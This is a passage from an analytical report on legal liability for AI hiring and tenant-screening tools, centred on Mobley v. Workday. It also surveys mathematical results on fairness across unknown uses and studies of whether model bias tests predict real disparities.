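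Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the EEOC had backed Mobley. But the age claim has a legal weakness. Federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, which include Illinois and Florida, have held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age statute. Judge Lin disagreed with them in a footnote to her 2024 order. If a higher court sides with those circuits, the collective loses its legal basis regardless of the statistical evidence.

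California law gives the plaintiffs another way to hold Workday liable. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), a suit by people with job offers over the medical screening they had to pass first, the California Supreme Court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can itself count as an employer under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA). Judge Lin relied on *Raines* on June 22, 2026, when she let the plaintiffs' California claims against Workday proceed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that she rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were. An agent is directly liable for its "own engagement in FEHA-regulated activities on the employer's behalf".

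Workday also argued that California was trying to regulate hiring in other states. The judge replied that the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters, and that wrongdoing in California does not fall outside the state's reach merely because the applicant lives elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have their headquarters in California. The ruling would help an out-of-state applicant suing one of them to answer the same objection, but the applicant would still have to show that the developer was acting for an employer.

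On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer configures them, and that a court could decide only job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

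### Who holds the evidence

To test a screening tool for disparate impact, an expert needs to know at least each applicant's job applied for, score, and age group or race, and what the employer did. Two rulings on May 29, 2026 kept the plaintiffs from getting much of this information, at least from Workday.

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, even though Workday hosts it. Under the federal rules, a party has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control" (CDF Labor Law, 2026), and the dispute was about control. Workday's contracts restrict its access to applicants' confidential data but make an exception for court orders. Judge Lin had thought in 2025 that this exception would probably let Workday gather what it needed to notify members of the collective, but Judge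 Beeler held that it did not give Workday a right to obtain the data on demand. Favro points out in *AI Governance* that customers could go to court to stop a disclosure.

Judge Beeler also held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias testing. Workday's lawyers had selected the test data, the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday did not waive the privilege by saying in a public "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. Judge Beeler accepted that the tests had "probative value" but did not think them the best evidence.

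The plaintiffs won access to Workday's own workforce filings because Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff. The filings will not help them much, because the standard federal report counts only employees, by race, sex and type of job, and so omits both rejected applicants and age.

The plaintiffs' remaining option is to subpoena the employers. Some employers they approached told them to ask Workday, and Judge Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate. The law accounts for only part of the delay. In the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), issued in January, Judge Lin noted that the plaintiffs' lawyers had received a customer list on October 7, 2025 and had not yet sent any subpoenas.

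The applicants' records from each job matter because a total across employers can mislead. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of both older and younger applicants at one employer, and 20% of both at another. If 200 older applicants go to the first employer and 800 to the second, the tool recommends 280 of the 1,000, or 28%. If 800 younger applicants go to the first and 200 to the second, it recommends 520, or 52%. The impact ratio is 28% divided by 52%, or about 0.54, although neither employer has any disparity. Totals can hide a real disparity in the same way. An expert therefore has to compare people who applied for the same or similar jobs, and only the employers can readily supply the records for that comparison.

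Workday now uses the shortage of evidence in its defense. In its November filings, it says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, that their expert therefore did not analyze age, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation. It adds that members of the collective report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it looks because most applicants fail with or without AI. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, roughly one for every 13 applications. A more informative test would be whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants widens when an employer switches a feature on.

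A company that relies on its test results in court normally loses the privilege and has to disclose them. But plaintiffs carry the burden of proof at the first step of a disparate impact case, so the supplier benefits when neither side presents data. Proposals to make suppliers disclose their tests would reduce that advantage.

A foundation model's developer would usually hold even less evidence. If an employer sends résumés to the developer's servers, the developer receives the text and returns a score but does not learn whom the employer interviewed. If the employer runs the model on its own machines, the developer receives nothing. A plaintiff would therefore have to build the statistical case almost entirely from the employer's records. But a developer that tests for bias when deciding whether to release a model, or publishes the results, would find it harder to claim that the testing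 was legal advice.

### Two tenant-screening cases

Courts reached different results for two products of the same company, SafeRent Solutions, formerly called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions.

*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* concerned CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's criminal records product. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had become severely disabled after an accident, to move into her apartment. CrimSAFE reported to the landlord's manager that he had a disqualifying record. The record was a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had dropped. Judge Vanessa Bryant refused to dismiss the Fair Housing Act claims in 2019 and cleared the case for trial in 2020. In 2023, after the trial, she ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims because the landlord had chosen which kinds of record would count and how far back to look, and it was the landlord who decided whether to refuse a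 tenant. She did find that CoreLogic had mishandled a request for Mikhail Arroyo's file, under a separate statute on consumer reports. The plaintiffs appealed the housing claims to the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, so her ruling on them may not be final.

In *Louis v. SafeRent*, Black and Hispanic renters challenged a score that SafeRent calculated with its own formula. They said the score relied on credit history and gave no weight to housing vouchers, which pay much of the holder's rent. Mary Louis said the management company had told her it could not override the result. In 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts let the housing claims against SafeRent proceed even though it was not a landlord. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in 2024, admitted no wrongdoing, and accepted limits on how it scores voucher holders for five years. A settlement sets no precedent, and SafeRent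 might have won at trial, as CoreLogic did.

Still, the two products differ in a way that fits Judge Lin's spreadsheet example. CrimSAFE sorted records into categories that the landlord had selected, while SafeRent chose its own criteria for a good tenant and turned them into a score. On this view, who supplied the criteria matters more than who made the final decision, and a supplier whose customers actually write their own criteria has a good defense.

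### What the statutes' wording changes

Employment and credit statutes specify the kinds of business they apply to, but the main provision of the Fair Housing Act prohibits certain acts without limiting the ban to landlords or sellers.

| Law | Whom or what it addresses | How a software supplier could come under it |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | An "employer", including "any agent"; also employment agencies and unions | An employer delegates a hiring function to it |
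| California's Fair Employment and Housing Act | Employers, including their business agents; also "any person" who aids or abets | It carries out regulated hiring activities for an employer, or knowingly helps one discriminate |
| Fair Housing Act | Acts that refuse or "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home | Its own product makes a home unavailable |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | "Any creditor" | It regularly extends or arranges credit |

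The housing wording is the most favorable to a claim against a supplier, because the plaintiff does not have to prove agency. The plaintiff must still prove causation, and in *Bank of America v. City of Miami* (2017) the Supreme Court required some direct relation between the defendant's conduct and the harm. A developer whose model is part of a scoring company's product is two steps from the refused tenant, one more than the scoring company, and would argue that the company's choices came between its model and the harm.

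Supplier liability is hardest to establish in credit. A company that merely sells a lender a scoring model does not extend or arrange credit. But Regulation B has also treated anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions as a creditor, and a vendor whose system approves loans automatically might qualify. A developer that supplies only the underlying language model almost certainly would not.

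The federal consumer-reporting law that caused problems for CoreLogic applies directly to suppliers of reports on people. In January 2026, applicants used it to sue Eightfold, another vendor of hiring software, in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), they object that Eightfold produces profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure. Suing under this law avoids the argument over agency, but the law deals with accuracy and disclosure, so a supplier could comply fully while its scores excluded one group far more than another.

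### Is a general-purpose model a spreadsheet or a screener?

Workday, Eightfold and SafeRent sell products made for one kind of decision. None of the cases against them addresses whether a foundation model developer can be an employer's agent, so the answer for developers has to be inferred from Judge Lin's reasoning about vendors.

In the résumé example, the employer asks the model for scores but does not specify how much a gap in employment should count, or whether ten years at a smaller firm counts for more than three at a larger one, so the model's output settles both. Under Judge Lin's test, which looks at the function the employer has delegated, the model is a screener. If the employer had asked only which applicants hold a forklift license, the same model would be doing what a spreadsheet does. Most real instructions fall between these two cases. If the employer asks for "strong communicators",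 it has set the criterion, but the model has to interpret it, and that interpretation may disadvantage people who write in a second language.

So the software can easily be a screener, but that does not settle whether its developer is an agent. An employer can delegate a decision to a program without having any understanding with the company that wrote it. The *Mobley* court did not have to separate the two questions because Workday knew that it was selling hiring software.

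A developer that only supplies an interface has the strongest defense against liability. It offers the model to all customers on the same terms, does not know which of them are hiring, and has not agreed to choose anyone's staff. A court that considered only function might still call the developer an agent, since the model does what a recruiter used to do. But that would make the developer an agent of every employer with an account, including those that had broken its terms of use, and a court seems unlikely to go that far on the word "agent" alone. The argument for liability is even weaker for downloadable models, because the developer takes no part in running them.

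Marketing can considerably strengthen the case against a supplier. Judge Lin twice used Workday's website against it. In 2024 she cited its promise to cut hiring time by "automatically dispositioning" candidates. In the 2025 order, when Workday denied that it recommends anybody, she quoted its advertisement for AI-driven "job recommendations". A developer that advertises a résumé-ranking template gives plaintiffs the same kind of evidence, because it has offered to perform a hiring function and the employer that uses the template has accepted. If the developer also sells an AI agent that searches for candidates and contacts them, a plaintiff may be able to revive the employment-agency theory. That theory failed against Workday because Mobley had not shown that Workday found people for employers.

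A developer that fine-tunes a model for one employer, by training it further on that employer's past hires, has the weakest grounds for denying that it acted as the employer's agent. It knows the jobs, has seen whom the employer preferred, and has adjusted the model to reproduce those preferences. The plaintiffs accuse Workday of something similar, which Workday disputes. But fine-tuning also makes it harder for applicants to many employers to sue as a group, because each employer then has a different model, and a disparity may come from one employer's own history rather than from anything the employers share.

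If an employer uses the developer's model through a vendor, the employer delegates screening to the vendor, which knows the purpose and usually writes the model's instructions. This makes the vendor the obvious defendant. A plaintiff could argue that the vendor then delegated screening to the developer, but would have to show that the developer took it on, and buying access to a general model is poor evidence of that. The vendor might try to recover its losses from the developer under their contract. Some newer statutes avoid the question of who delegated what by assigning separate duties to developers and deployers.

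A developer can be liable for aiding and abetting without being the employer's agent, and under California law this liability can extend to "any person". The difficulty is showing that the developer knew about the discrimination. A claim against a developer that knows only generally that employers use its model to rank applicants is no stronger than Mobley's was against Workday in 2024, when he could not name an employer whose discrimination Workday knew about. The claim would be stronger if a customer sent the developer selection rates showing that the model was excluding older applicants from a particular job without good reason, and the developer kept helping that customer run the same screen.

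## Can a model be fair across uses that are not yet known?

A developer held responsible for disparities in its customers' decisions would want to know whether it could have built a model that stays fair in every later use, including uses nobody has thought of yet. Computer scientists have proved theorems about several versions of this question. Some rule out any such guarantee, but others show that one model can serve many later decisions well, even when their costs, cutoffs or populations differ, as long as the outcome being predicted stays the same.

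### Three definitions of fairness

Suppose a model gives each person a score S. The deployer then decides whether to select the person, with D = 1 if it does and D = 0 if it doesn't. Y is the outcome that matters to the deployer, say 1 if the person would do the job well and 0 otherwise. A and B are two groups.

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in both groups, which means an impact ratio of 1:

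Pr(D = 1 | A) = Pr(D = 1 | B)

Equalized odds requires the deployer to select the same share of each group's good performers, and also the same share of each group's poor performers:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 0 and y = 1

Calibration within groups requires a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it. Of the people who score 0.7, 70% should do the job well in either group:

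Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, B) = s

An auditor can check demographic parity without knowing the outcome Y, but needs a cutoff and a population. Calibration requires no cutoff, but it is undefined until someone specifies Y. Equalized odds requires Y, a cutoff and a population. In a disparate impact case, demographic parity is closest to the comparison of selection rates at step one, and calibration is closer to the validation evidence at step two.

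The definitions also conflict. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, labeled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer replied that the score was calibrated. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how other researchers then proved that if the groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score cannot also have equal error rates unless it predicts perfectly.

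When two groups have different base rates, a deployer can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only by selecting good and poor performers at the same rate. Let a and b be the base rates of groups A and B, the shares of people who are good performers (Y = 1). Under equalized odds, the deployer selects the same share t of good performers in both groups, and the same share f of poor performers. The selection rate is then at + (1 − a)f for group A and bt + (1 − b)f for group B, a difference of (a − b)(t − f). Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero, which is possible with unequal base rates only if t = f. With base rates of 60% and 40%, t = 80% and f = 30%, the selection rates are 60% and 50%.

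Matsui Smola and Smola extend this to decisions that are only roughly fair. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in t and f must be at least (a − b)(t − f), which is 10 percentage points here. An employer can choose which kind of unfairness to accept, but it can't reduce the total below this minimum without making its decisions less informative. The minimum depends on the base rates for a particular job and population, so a developer can't calculate it before knowing them.

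### One model, different impact ratios

A model can meet a fairness definition in one use and fail the same definition in another. Suppose a model scores 100 people from each group as high, medium or low, and these scores meet the definition in one town. The model could fail it in a second town, where the members of group B happen to have different scores.

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
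| Group A, both towns | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Group B, first town | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Group B, second town | 40 | 40 | 20 |

In the first town, a deployer that accepts medium and high scores selects 80 people from each group, a ratio of 1.0. Another deployer there uses the same model but accepts only high scores, and selects 40 people from group A and 20 from group B, a ratio of 0.5. In the second town, a deployer that uses the same model and accepts only high scores selects 40 people from each group, a ratio of 1.0.

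Calibration would not help. Suppose that in both groups in the first town, 90% of high scorers, 50% of medium scorers and 10% of low scorers would do the job well. A model that outputs those percentages as its scores is perfectly calibrated. Group A then has 58 good performers and group B has 50. The strict rule selects 36 of the 58 (62%) but only 18 of the 50 (36%). The lenient rule selects nearly all the good performers in both groups, but also 57% of group A's poor performers and 64% of group B's. So neither deployer satisfies equalized odds, and the strict one has an impact ratio of 0.5.

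A developer that had tested only the lenient rule would have reported a ratio of 1.0. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, for any finite list of fairness tests, a model can similarly pass them all and still fail another. They treat the difference between the two groups' data as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each test as a direction in that space. A model passes a test if the test's direction is at right angles to the difference. If the model passes every test on the list and the groups still differ, it fails a further test that points in the direction of the difference.

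The theorem is less of a problem for a law that specifies which differences between groups matter, because the further test might measure something of no legal interest, such as punctuation in cover letters. A short list of tests can also be enough for a limited question. With three score levels, there are only two cutoffs to check (apart from accepting everybody or nobody), and a developer that checked both would have a complete answer about demographic parity in that population. It still could not call the model fair without specifying the tests and the people they covered.

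### The case against a fair language model

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose language model cannot be fair under these definitions, even on a single metric.

They begin with unawareness, the practice of keeping race, sex and similar attributes out of a model's data. A developer can't remove these attributes from ordinary text the way a lender can delete a spreadsheet column. In their example, Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal, and deleting Portugal would remove the reason. Language models can also guess people's age, location and gender from what they write on Reddit. This part of the argument is convincing, but it matters less for disparate impact than for disparate treatment, because a rule that ignores race can still have a disparate impact, as Duke Power's diploma requirement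 did.

The second part of the argument is that a language model is used in many contexts. Testers can evaluate a tool for predicting reoffending on the defendants in one jurisdiction, but a language model has no such target population, since its training text is not a sample of people. Different uses also call for different information. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need to know a patient's, and a model stripped of every attribute that is sensitive in some context would be of little use to anyone. Developers would have to change how the model uses such information in one task without changing how it does so in others, which Anthis and colleagues call infeasible with current methods.

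That is a good argument against permanently erasing information from a model. It is weaker against a model that learns its task at the time of use, and then ignores sex for the lender and considers it for the doctor. Anthis and colleagues accept that models may eventually obey a general command to be fair in context. There is some evidence that at least part of the work of making a model fair can carry over between tasks. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) describes a second model, trained once to judge the fairness of a small language model's reasoning. Without task-specific tuning, it narrowed the measured gaps in three kinds of task and for four protected attributes, and it did not reduce accuracy. However, the gaps did not disappear, and three tasks are very few compared with everything people do with language models.

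The third part, on combining models, relies on a theorem discussed below. The paper contains no proofs of its own. According to its limitations section, the claims "were not developed mathematically", the results of a formal analysis would depend on the assumptions made, and new frameworks might get around the problems. "Impossibility" in the title is best read as a judgment, supported by theorems from other work, that nobody knows how to solve these problems.

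### Why no representation is fair for every task

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves one of those theorems, that data about people cannot in general be converted into a form that makes every decision rule using it fair. The idea of such a form, called a fair representation, dates from 2013. If it worked, a developer could meet its fairness duty once, before anyone chose a use.

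In this setup, a representation F converts each person x into F(x). The user sees only F(x) and can apply any yes-or-no rule to it. The representation is "adversarially fair" if every such rule is fair, including rules a malicious user might choose.

The proof for demographic parity is short. If a rule selects some people and rejects others, it must be possible to find people in one group whom it selects and people in the other whom it rejects. In a population made up only of those people, half from each group, the selection rates are 100% and 0%. Every useful representation allows some rule of this kind, so none can guarantee demographic parity for all populations. In the example above, the strict rule would produce these rates in a town where everyone in group A scored high and everyone in group B scored medium.

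Earlier researchers had reported fair representations that seemed to work, but Lechner and colleagues explain that the designers had access to the data on which they later measured fairness. A university that knows this year's applicants to one program may be able to design a fair representation for them, but next year's applicants, or another program's, will be different.

Their main theorem keeps the population fixed and changes the task. Suppose there are two jobs, and different people are suited to each. For at least one job, the share of suitable people differs between the groups. Then no representation can do all of the following:

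- guarantee equalized odds for the first job, whatever rule the user applies;
- guarantee it for the second job too;
- allow perfectly accurate selection for both jobs.

To see why, suppose a representation did all three. Because it allows perfect accuracy, a user can build one rule that selects exactly the people suited to the first job and another that does the same for the second. The fairness guarantee covers every rule, so it must also cover a user who fills either job with the other job's rule. Each group consists of people suited to both jobs, only the first, only the second, or neither. If both mismatched uses satisfy equalized odds, these four categories must have the same proportions in both groups. For example, the first job's rule must select the same share of each group's people who are unsuited to the second job, so the ratio of "only the first" to "neither" must be the same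 in both groups. But then each job has the same share of suitable people in both groups, which contradicts the assumption. A trivial exception is a pair of tasks with exactly opposite answers, which are really one task.

The contradiction comes from someone using the wrong rule for the job. An employer that used the perfect rule for the job being filled would satisfy equalized odds, since it would select every good performer and no poor ones. The theorem therefore shows that a model informative enough for two different jobs is also informative enough for someone to use unfairly, not that a general model must be unfair in each of its uses. Unfair use is even harder to prevent with a language model, because the employer keeps the original résumé and is not limited to what the model passes on.

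Perfect accuracy is also an extreme requirement, and later work drops it. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers approximate guarantees of several kinds of fairness for unknown tasks, but the guarantees tighten only as the representation becomes less able to tell people apart. Matsui Smola and Smola proved in 2026 that if base rates differ, features that satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds contain no information about the outcome. They list finding the best features for a whole family of tasks as an open problem.

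*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that learning from a finite amount of data can produce a disparity even on a noise-free task that has a perfectly fair and accurate solution. No training method can therefore guarantee fairness for every possible distribution of data. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) substitutes tasks for groups in the older mathematics and obtains a matching impossibility theorem. That theorem concerns even performance across tasks, which differs from fairness to people, since a model could be equally good at ranking nurses and drivers and still disadvantage the same group in both.

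### Fair parts can make an unfair whole

A model is usually one part of a longer process, and the whole process can be unfair even when each part is fair. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example. Everyone in group B has medium qualifications and a 75% chance of passing a screen. Half of group A is highly qualified and always passes, and the other half has low qualifications and passes 50% of the time, so group A also passes at a rate of 75%.

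If everyone applies to two employers that use such a screen, and the results are independent, 93.75% of group B passes at least once (1 − 0.25²). In group A, the highly qualified half always passes and 75% of the other half passes at least once, for an average of 87.5%.

If applicants must instead pass several screens in a row, the advantage reverses and grows much larger. After five independent screens, about 24% of group B remains (0.75⁵), compared with about 52% of group A, nearly all from its highly qualified half. The impact ratio is about 0.46, although every screen had a ratio of exactly 1.0. This result depends on the screens being independent. If all five used the same model in the same way, they might reject the same people each time, which would keep the ratio at 1.0.

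Dwork and Ilvento also prove a more general theorem about tasks that compete for the same person's attention. It uses individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances. For example, two equally qualified people might each have a 50% chance of seeing a job advertisement. A grocery advertisement then takes priority in the same slot and, for reasons that are legitimate for selling groceries, goes to one of them 80% of the time and to the other 20%. The job advertisement now reaches the first person 10% of the time and the second 40%. The theorem is that for any two tasks with nontrivial standards of similarity, some pair of individually fair systems will interfere in this way, whatever rule decides which task takes priority.

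The platform could avoid the damage by first choosing at random which advertiser gets the slot and only then applying that advertiser's fair rule, though it would show fewer advertisements. Some combinations are harmless, and parts that look unfair can form a fair system. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately is not enough to establish whether a system is fair or unfair. Neither an employer nor an applicant who sues can therefore rely on the model's test results alone.

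### What a developer can promise in advance

The positive results start from a stronger form of calibration. A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated in each of a large collection of groups, which may overlap. If p(X) is its prediction for a person with characteristics X, then for every group G in the collection and every prediction v:

E[Y | p(X) = v, X in G] ≈ v

Ordinary calibration over the whole population can hide errors that cancel out, such as predictions that are too high for young women and too low for older men. A multicalibration algorithm removes these errors during training by repeatedly finding a group whose predictions are off and correcting them, until it finds no more such groups. This does not reduce accuracy, because perfect predictions would also be multicalibrated.

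Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, discovered that a multicalibrated predictor is useful for decisions whose costs nobody knew during training. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient has a heart condition. Doctors may use the prediction to recommend aspirin or to recommend a risky procedure. If missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one, they should treat anybody with a probability above 10%. If treating a healthy patient is four times as bad as missing a sick one, the threshold is 80%. With the true probabilities, one model would serve both purposes. Nobody can learn the true probabilities in general, so Gopalan and colleagues ask for something weaker. An omnipredictor must do about as well as the best rule in some comparison class C, for every loss function ℓ (a formula for the cost of mistakes) in a large family:

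E[ℓ(Y, k(p(X)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(Y, c(X))] + ε

Here k turns a prediction into the action that would be best under ℓ if the prediction were the true probability, and ε is a small error. They prove that a predictor multicalibrated for C meets this standard for all convex losses that satisfy a mild smoothness condition. The guarantee can fail for other losses, or against rules more complicated than those in C.

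However, an omnipredictor is not necessarily fair. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, October 2026) proved that it need not even be right on average. If a predictor is an omnipredictor, so is any other whose predictions all lie between the original's and the truth. When the true pattern is too complex for the comparison class, this allows omnipredictors whose average prediction is off by at least 25 percentage points. A regulator that wanted accurate predictions for each group would have to ask for multicalibration itself, not just good performance across many losses.

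Two papers from 2022 extend the method to fairness requirements that the deployer chooses later. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) lets the deployer treat the predictions as true probabilities and search for the best decisions subject to its own conditions, such as a limited budget, demographic parity or equalized odds. The developer must know in advance which groups the conditions will mention. In *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) handle overlapping groups more efficiently, with one adjustable number per group. They argue that developers should not train a model to equalize error rates, even if that is the eventual goal. Training for one such goal loses information that a deployer would need for another, whereas a multicalibrated model lets the deployer choose the goal later.

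The obstacle for an American employer is section 703(l) of Title VII, because the adjustment moves the cutoff according to a person's group. Globus-Harris and colleagues say their method applies only where it is lawful to consider group membership, which they note it often isn't in American consumer lending. The multicalibrated score would still be lawful to use with one cutoff for everyone, but the ratio could then be 0.5, as in the first town.

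The population can change as well. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) considers a hospital that wants to use its own patients' data to estimate outcomes at other hospitals with different patients. The usual method reweights the data separately for each new hospital. The paper proves that a single multicalibrated predictor can do about as well for any of them, and that the weaker property of being right on average in each group is already enough. In the example with two towns, the predictor would estimate that 50% of group B would do the job well in the first town and 58% in the second, without any retraining. This works only if people with the same characteristics have the same chance of a good outcome everywhere. An employer with better training or a worse manager could break that assumption. Correct estimates of outcomes also do not equalize selection rates.

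### The outcome has to stay the same

| Result | What can remain unknown during training | What must be known or stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Omnipredictors (Gopalan and colleagues) | The costs of mistakes, and so the cutoff | The outcome and the population |
| Omnipredictors with constraints (Hu and colleagues; Globus-Harris and colleagues) | The costs and the fairness requirement | The outcome, the population and the groups |
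| Universal adaptability (Kim and colleagues) | The makeup of the population | The outcome and its link to people's characteristics |

All of these methods need examples labeled with the outcome Y. A credit-scoring company has such examples in its records of past loans, because the outcome it predicts is always whether the borrower repays. A foundation model's developer cannot collect them for tasks it has not thought of.

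Suppose the people in the first town keep the same scores but are considered for a second job, in which 80% of group B's medium scorers would do well and all the other percentages are unchanged. Group B now has 68 good performers and group A has 58. An employer that accepts only high scores still selects 40 people from group A and 20 from group B, even though group B is better suited to the work. The predictor was perfectly calibrated for the first job, but no guarantee about that job protects group B in the second, because the data never included the second job's outcome.

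A developer could have its model predict each of a hundred named outcomes separately and, if it had the data, make each prediction multicalibrated. That would cover many foreseeable uses, but not uses that depend on an outcome outside the list. It also would not cover a request for "a score out of 100" for a résumé, where the user hasn't said what outcome the score should predict.

### What this leaves for the law

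These theorems rule out some duties. A statute could not sensibly require a developer to guarantee equal selection rates in every use, because for any model that distinguishes between people, some rule based on it selects groups at unequal rates in some population. It also could not sensibly require a model to meet every definition of fairness at once where base rates differ. A certificate that a model is "fair" would have no clear meaning unless it specified a task, a population and a test, and a deployer should not be able to rely on one without them as a defense.

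Disparate impact law has never required a guarantee of equal results. The impossibility results concern guarantees for all populations or all tasks, including very unusual ones. They do not excuse a disparity that appears among ordinary applicants in a common use and that the developer could have reduced with little effort. Empirical bias tests are needed to find out how often this happens.

A developer's choices affect fairness even though fairness also depends on the deployer. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, found that making a base model satisfy certain fairness criteria changes the trade-offs between fairness and performance in the models that other companies build on it, even if those companies define fairness differently. They add that choosing not to pursue fairness in the base model also has consequences, and that a company further down the chain may be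 unable to reverse the developer's choices.

Fairness duties are therefore mathematically possible when they are tied to a specific outcome or to foreseeable uses. A law could ask a vendor with a fixed outcome and good records to make its predictions calibrated within each group. It could ask the developer of a general model to test the uses it can foresee, at several cutoffs and on more than one population. A developer that published only the ratio of 1.0 from the lenient rule would mislead the deployer using the strict one. If it published the full distribution of scores for each group, that deployer could calculate the ratio of 0.5 before rejecting anybody, and could then check whether its own applicants resembled the test population.

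## Do bias tests on a model predict disparities in its use?

The theorems show that a model can pass a fairness test in one use and fail it in another, but not how often this happens with real models and ordinary applicants. To find out, researchers run a bias test on a model, apply the model to a task, and check whether the test predicted disparities in that use. In most of these studies the test predicted poorly, though it did best when it closely resembled the use.

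### Three ways to test a model

A stereotype benchmark is a set of short questions that a model might answer by relying on a stereotype. The best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA (question answering), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. A BBQ-style question mentions a boy and a girl in a math class and asks which of them is bad at math. One version doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is that nobody can know. Another version states that the boy failed the exam, and the tester checks whether the model follows the evidence or the stereotype. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bias in Language Models* that hardly any real user would ask a model to guess such a thing about two strangers.

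A name-swap test changes only the name on a résumé, for example from Emily to Lakisha. Economists developed the method by mailing fictitious résumés to employers. In an experiment in Boston and Chicago, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapt the method by telling a language model that it is a hiring manager, showing it a job posting and one candidate's profile, and asking it to answer only "yes" (for a phone screen) or "no".

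To test a model with a decision prompt, the tester describes a person in a paragraph, asks whether to grant them a loan, a job or some other benefit, and then varies only the person's group. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) uses 116 scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic generated with a language model in a 2023 study. For example, a tester might describe a shopkeeper's finances and ask whether to approve her loan, making her a white woman in one version and a Black woman in the next.

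All of these are model-level tests that use invented people and involve no real decision. Name swaps and decision prompts at least imitate a decision. Stereotype benchmarks are further removed from one, and much of the research is about whether that matters.

### Word associations and fine-tuned classifiers

Older language software represented each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that placed words with similar uses close together. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures stereotypes in that arrangement. For a word w and two word lists A and B, such as male words and female words, it calculates

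s(w, A, B) = average similarity of w to A − average similarity of w to B

One kind of bias test compares a model's result for one set of words, such as "programmer" and "engineer", with its result for another, such as words about family. Researchers call this an intrinsic measure because it measures something inside the model. An extrinsic measure is based on errors in a task, such as how often a hiring classifier wrongly rejects qualified women compared with qualified men.

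In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested whether WEAT predicts such errors. They trained embeddings with two common algorithms and used them in systems that worked out whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. They then made the embeddings more or less biased and measured WEAT and the task errors again, across hundreds of trained models. In most conditions, the two were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. They rose and fell together in a handful of conditions, most clearly for pronouns with one of the two algorithms.

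Mismatched tests explain part of this. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) took the word lists for WEAT from the task's data set and found moderate to high correlations with some task measures, but little or none with others. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took an intrinsic measure that correlated strongly with task errors when both were calculated on the same data, recalculated it on different data, and found almost no correlation (r² = 0.025). *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that some intrinsic measures tracked bias in occupation classifiers much better than others did. A test matched to the task can therefore predict well, but developers can match tests only to tasks they know about.

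*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a developer can remove a bias before release and have it stay removed. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model tiny by current standards, for two tasks: predicting people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns deleted, and flagging toxic comments in a set of nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

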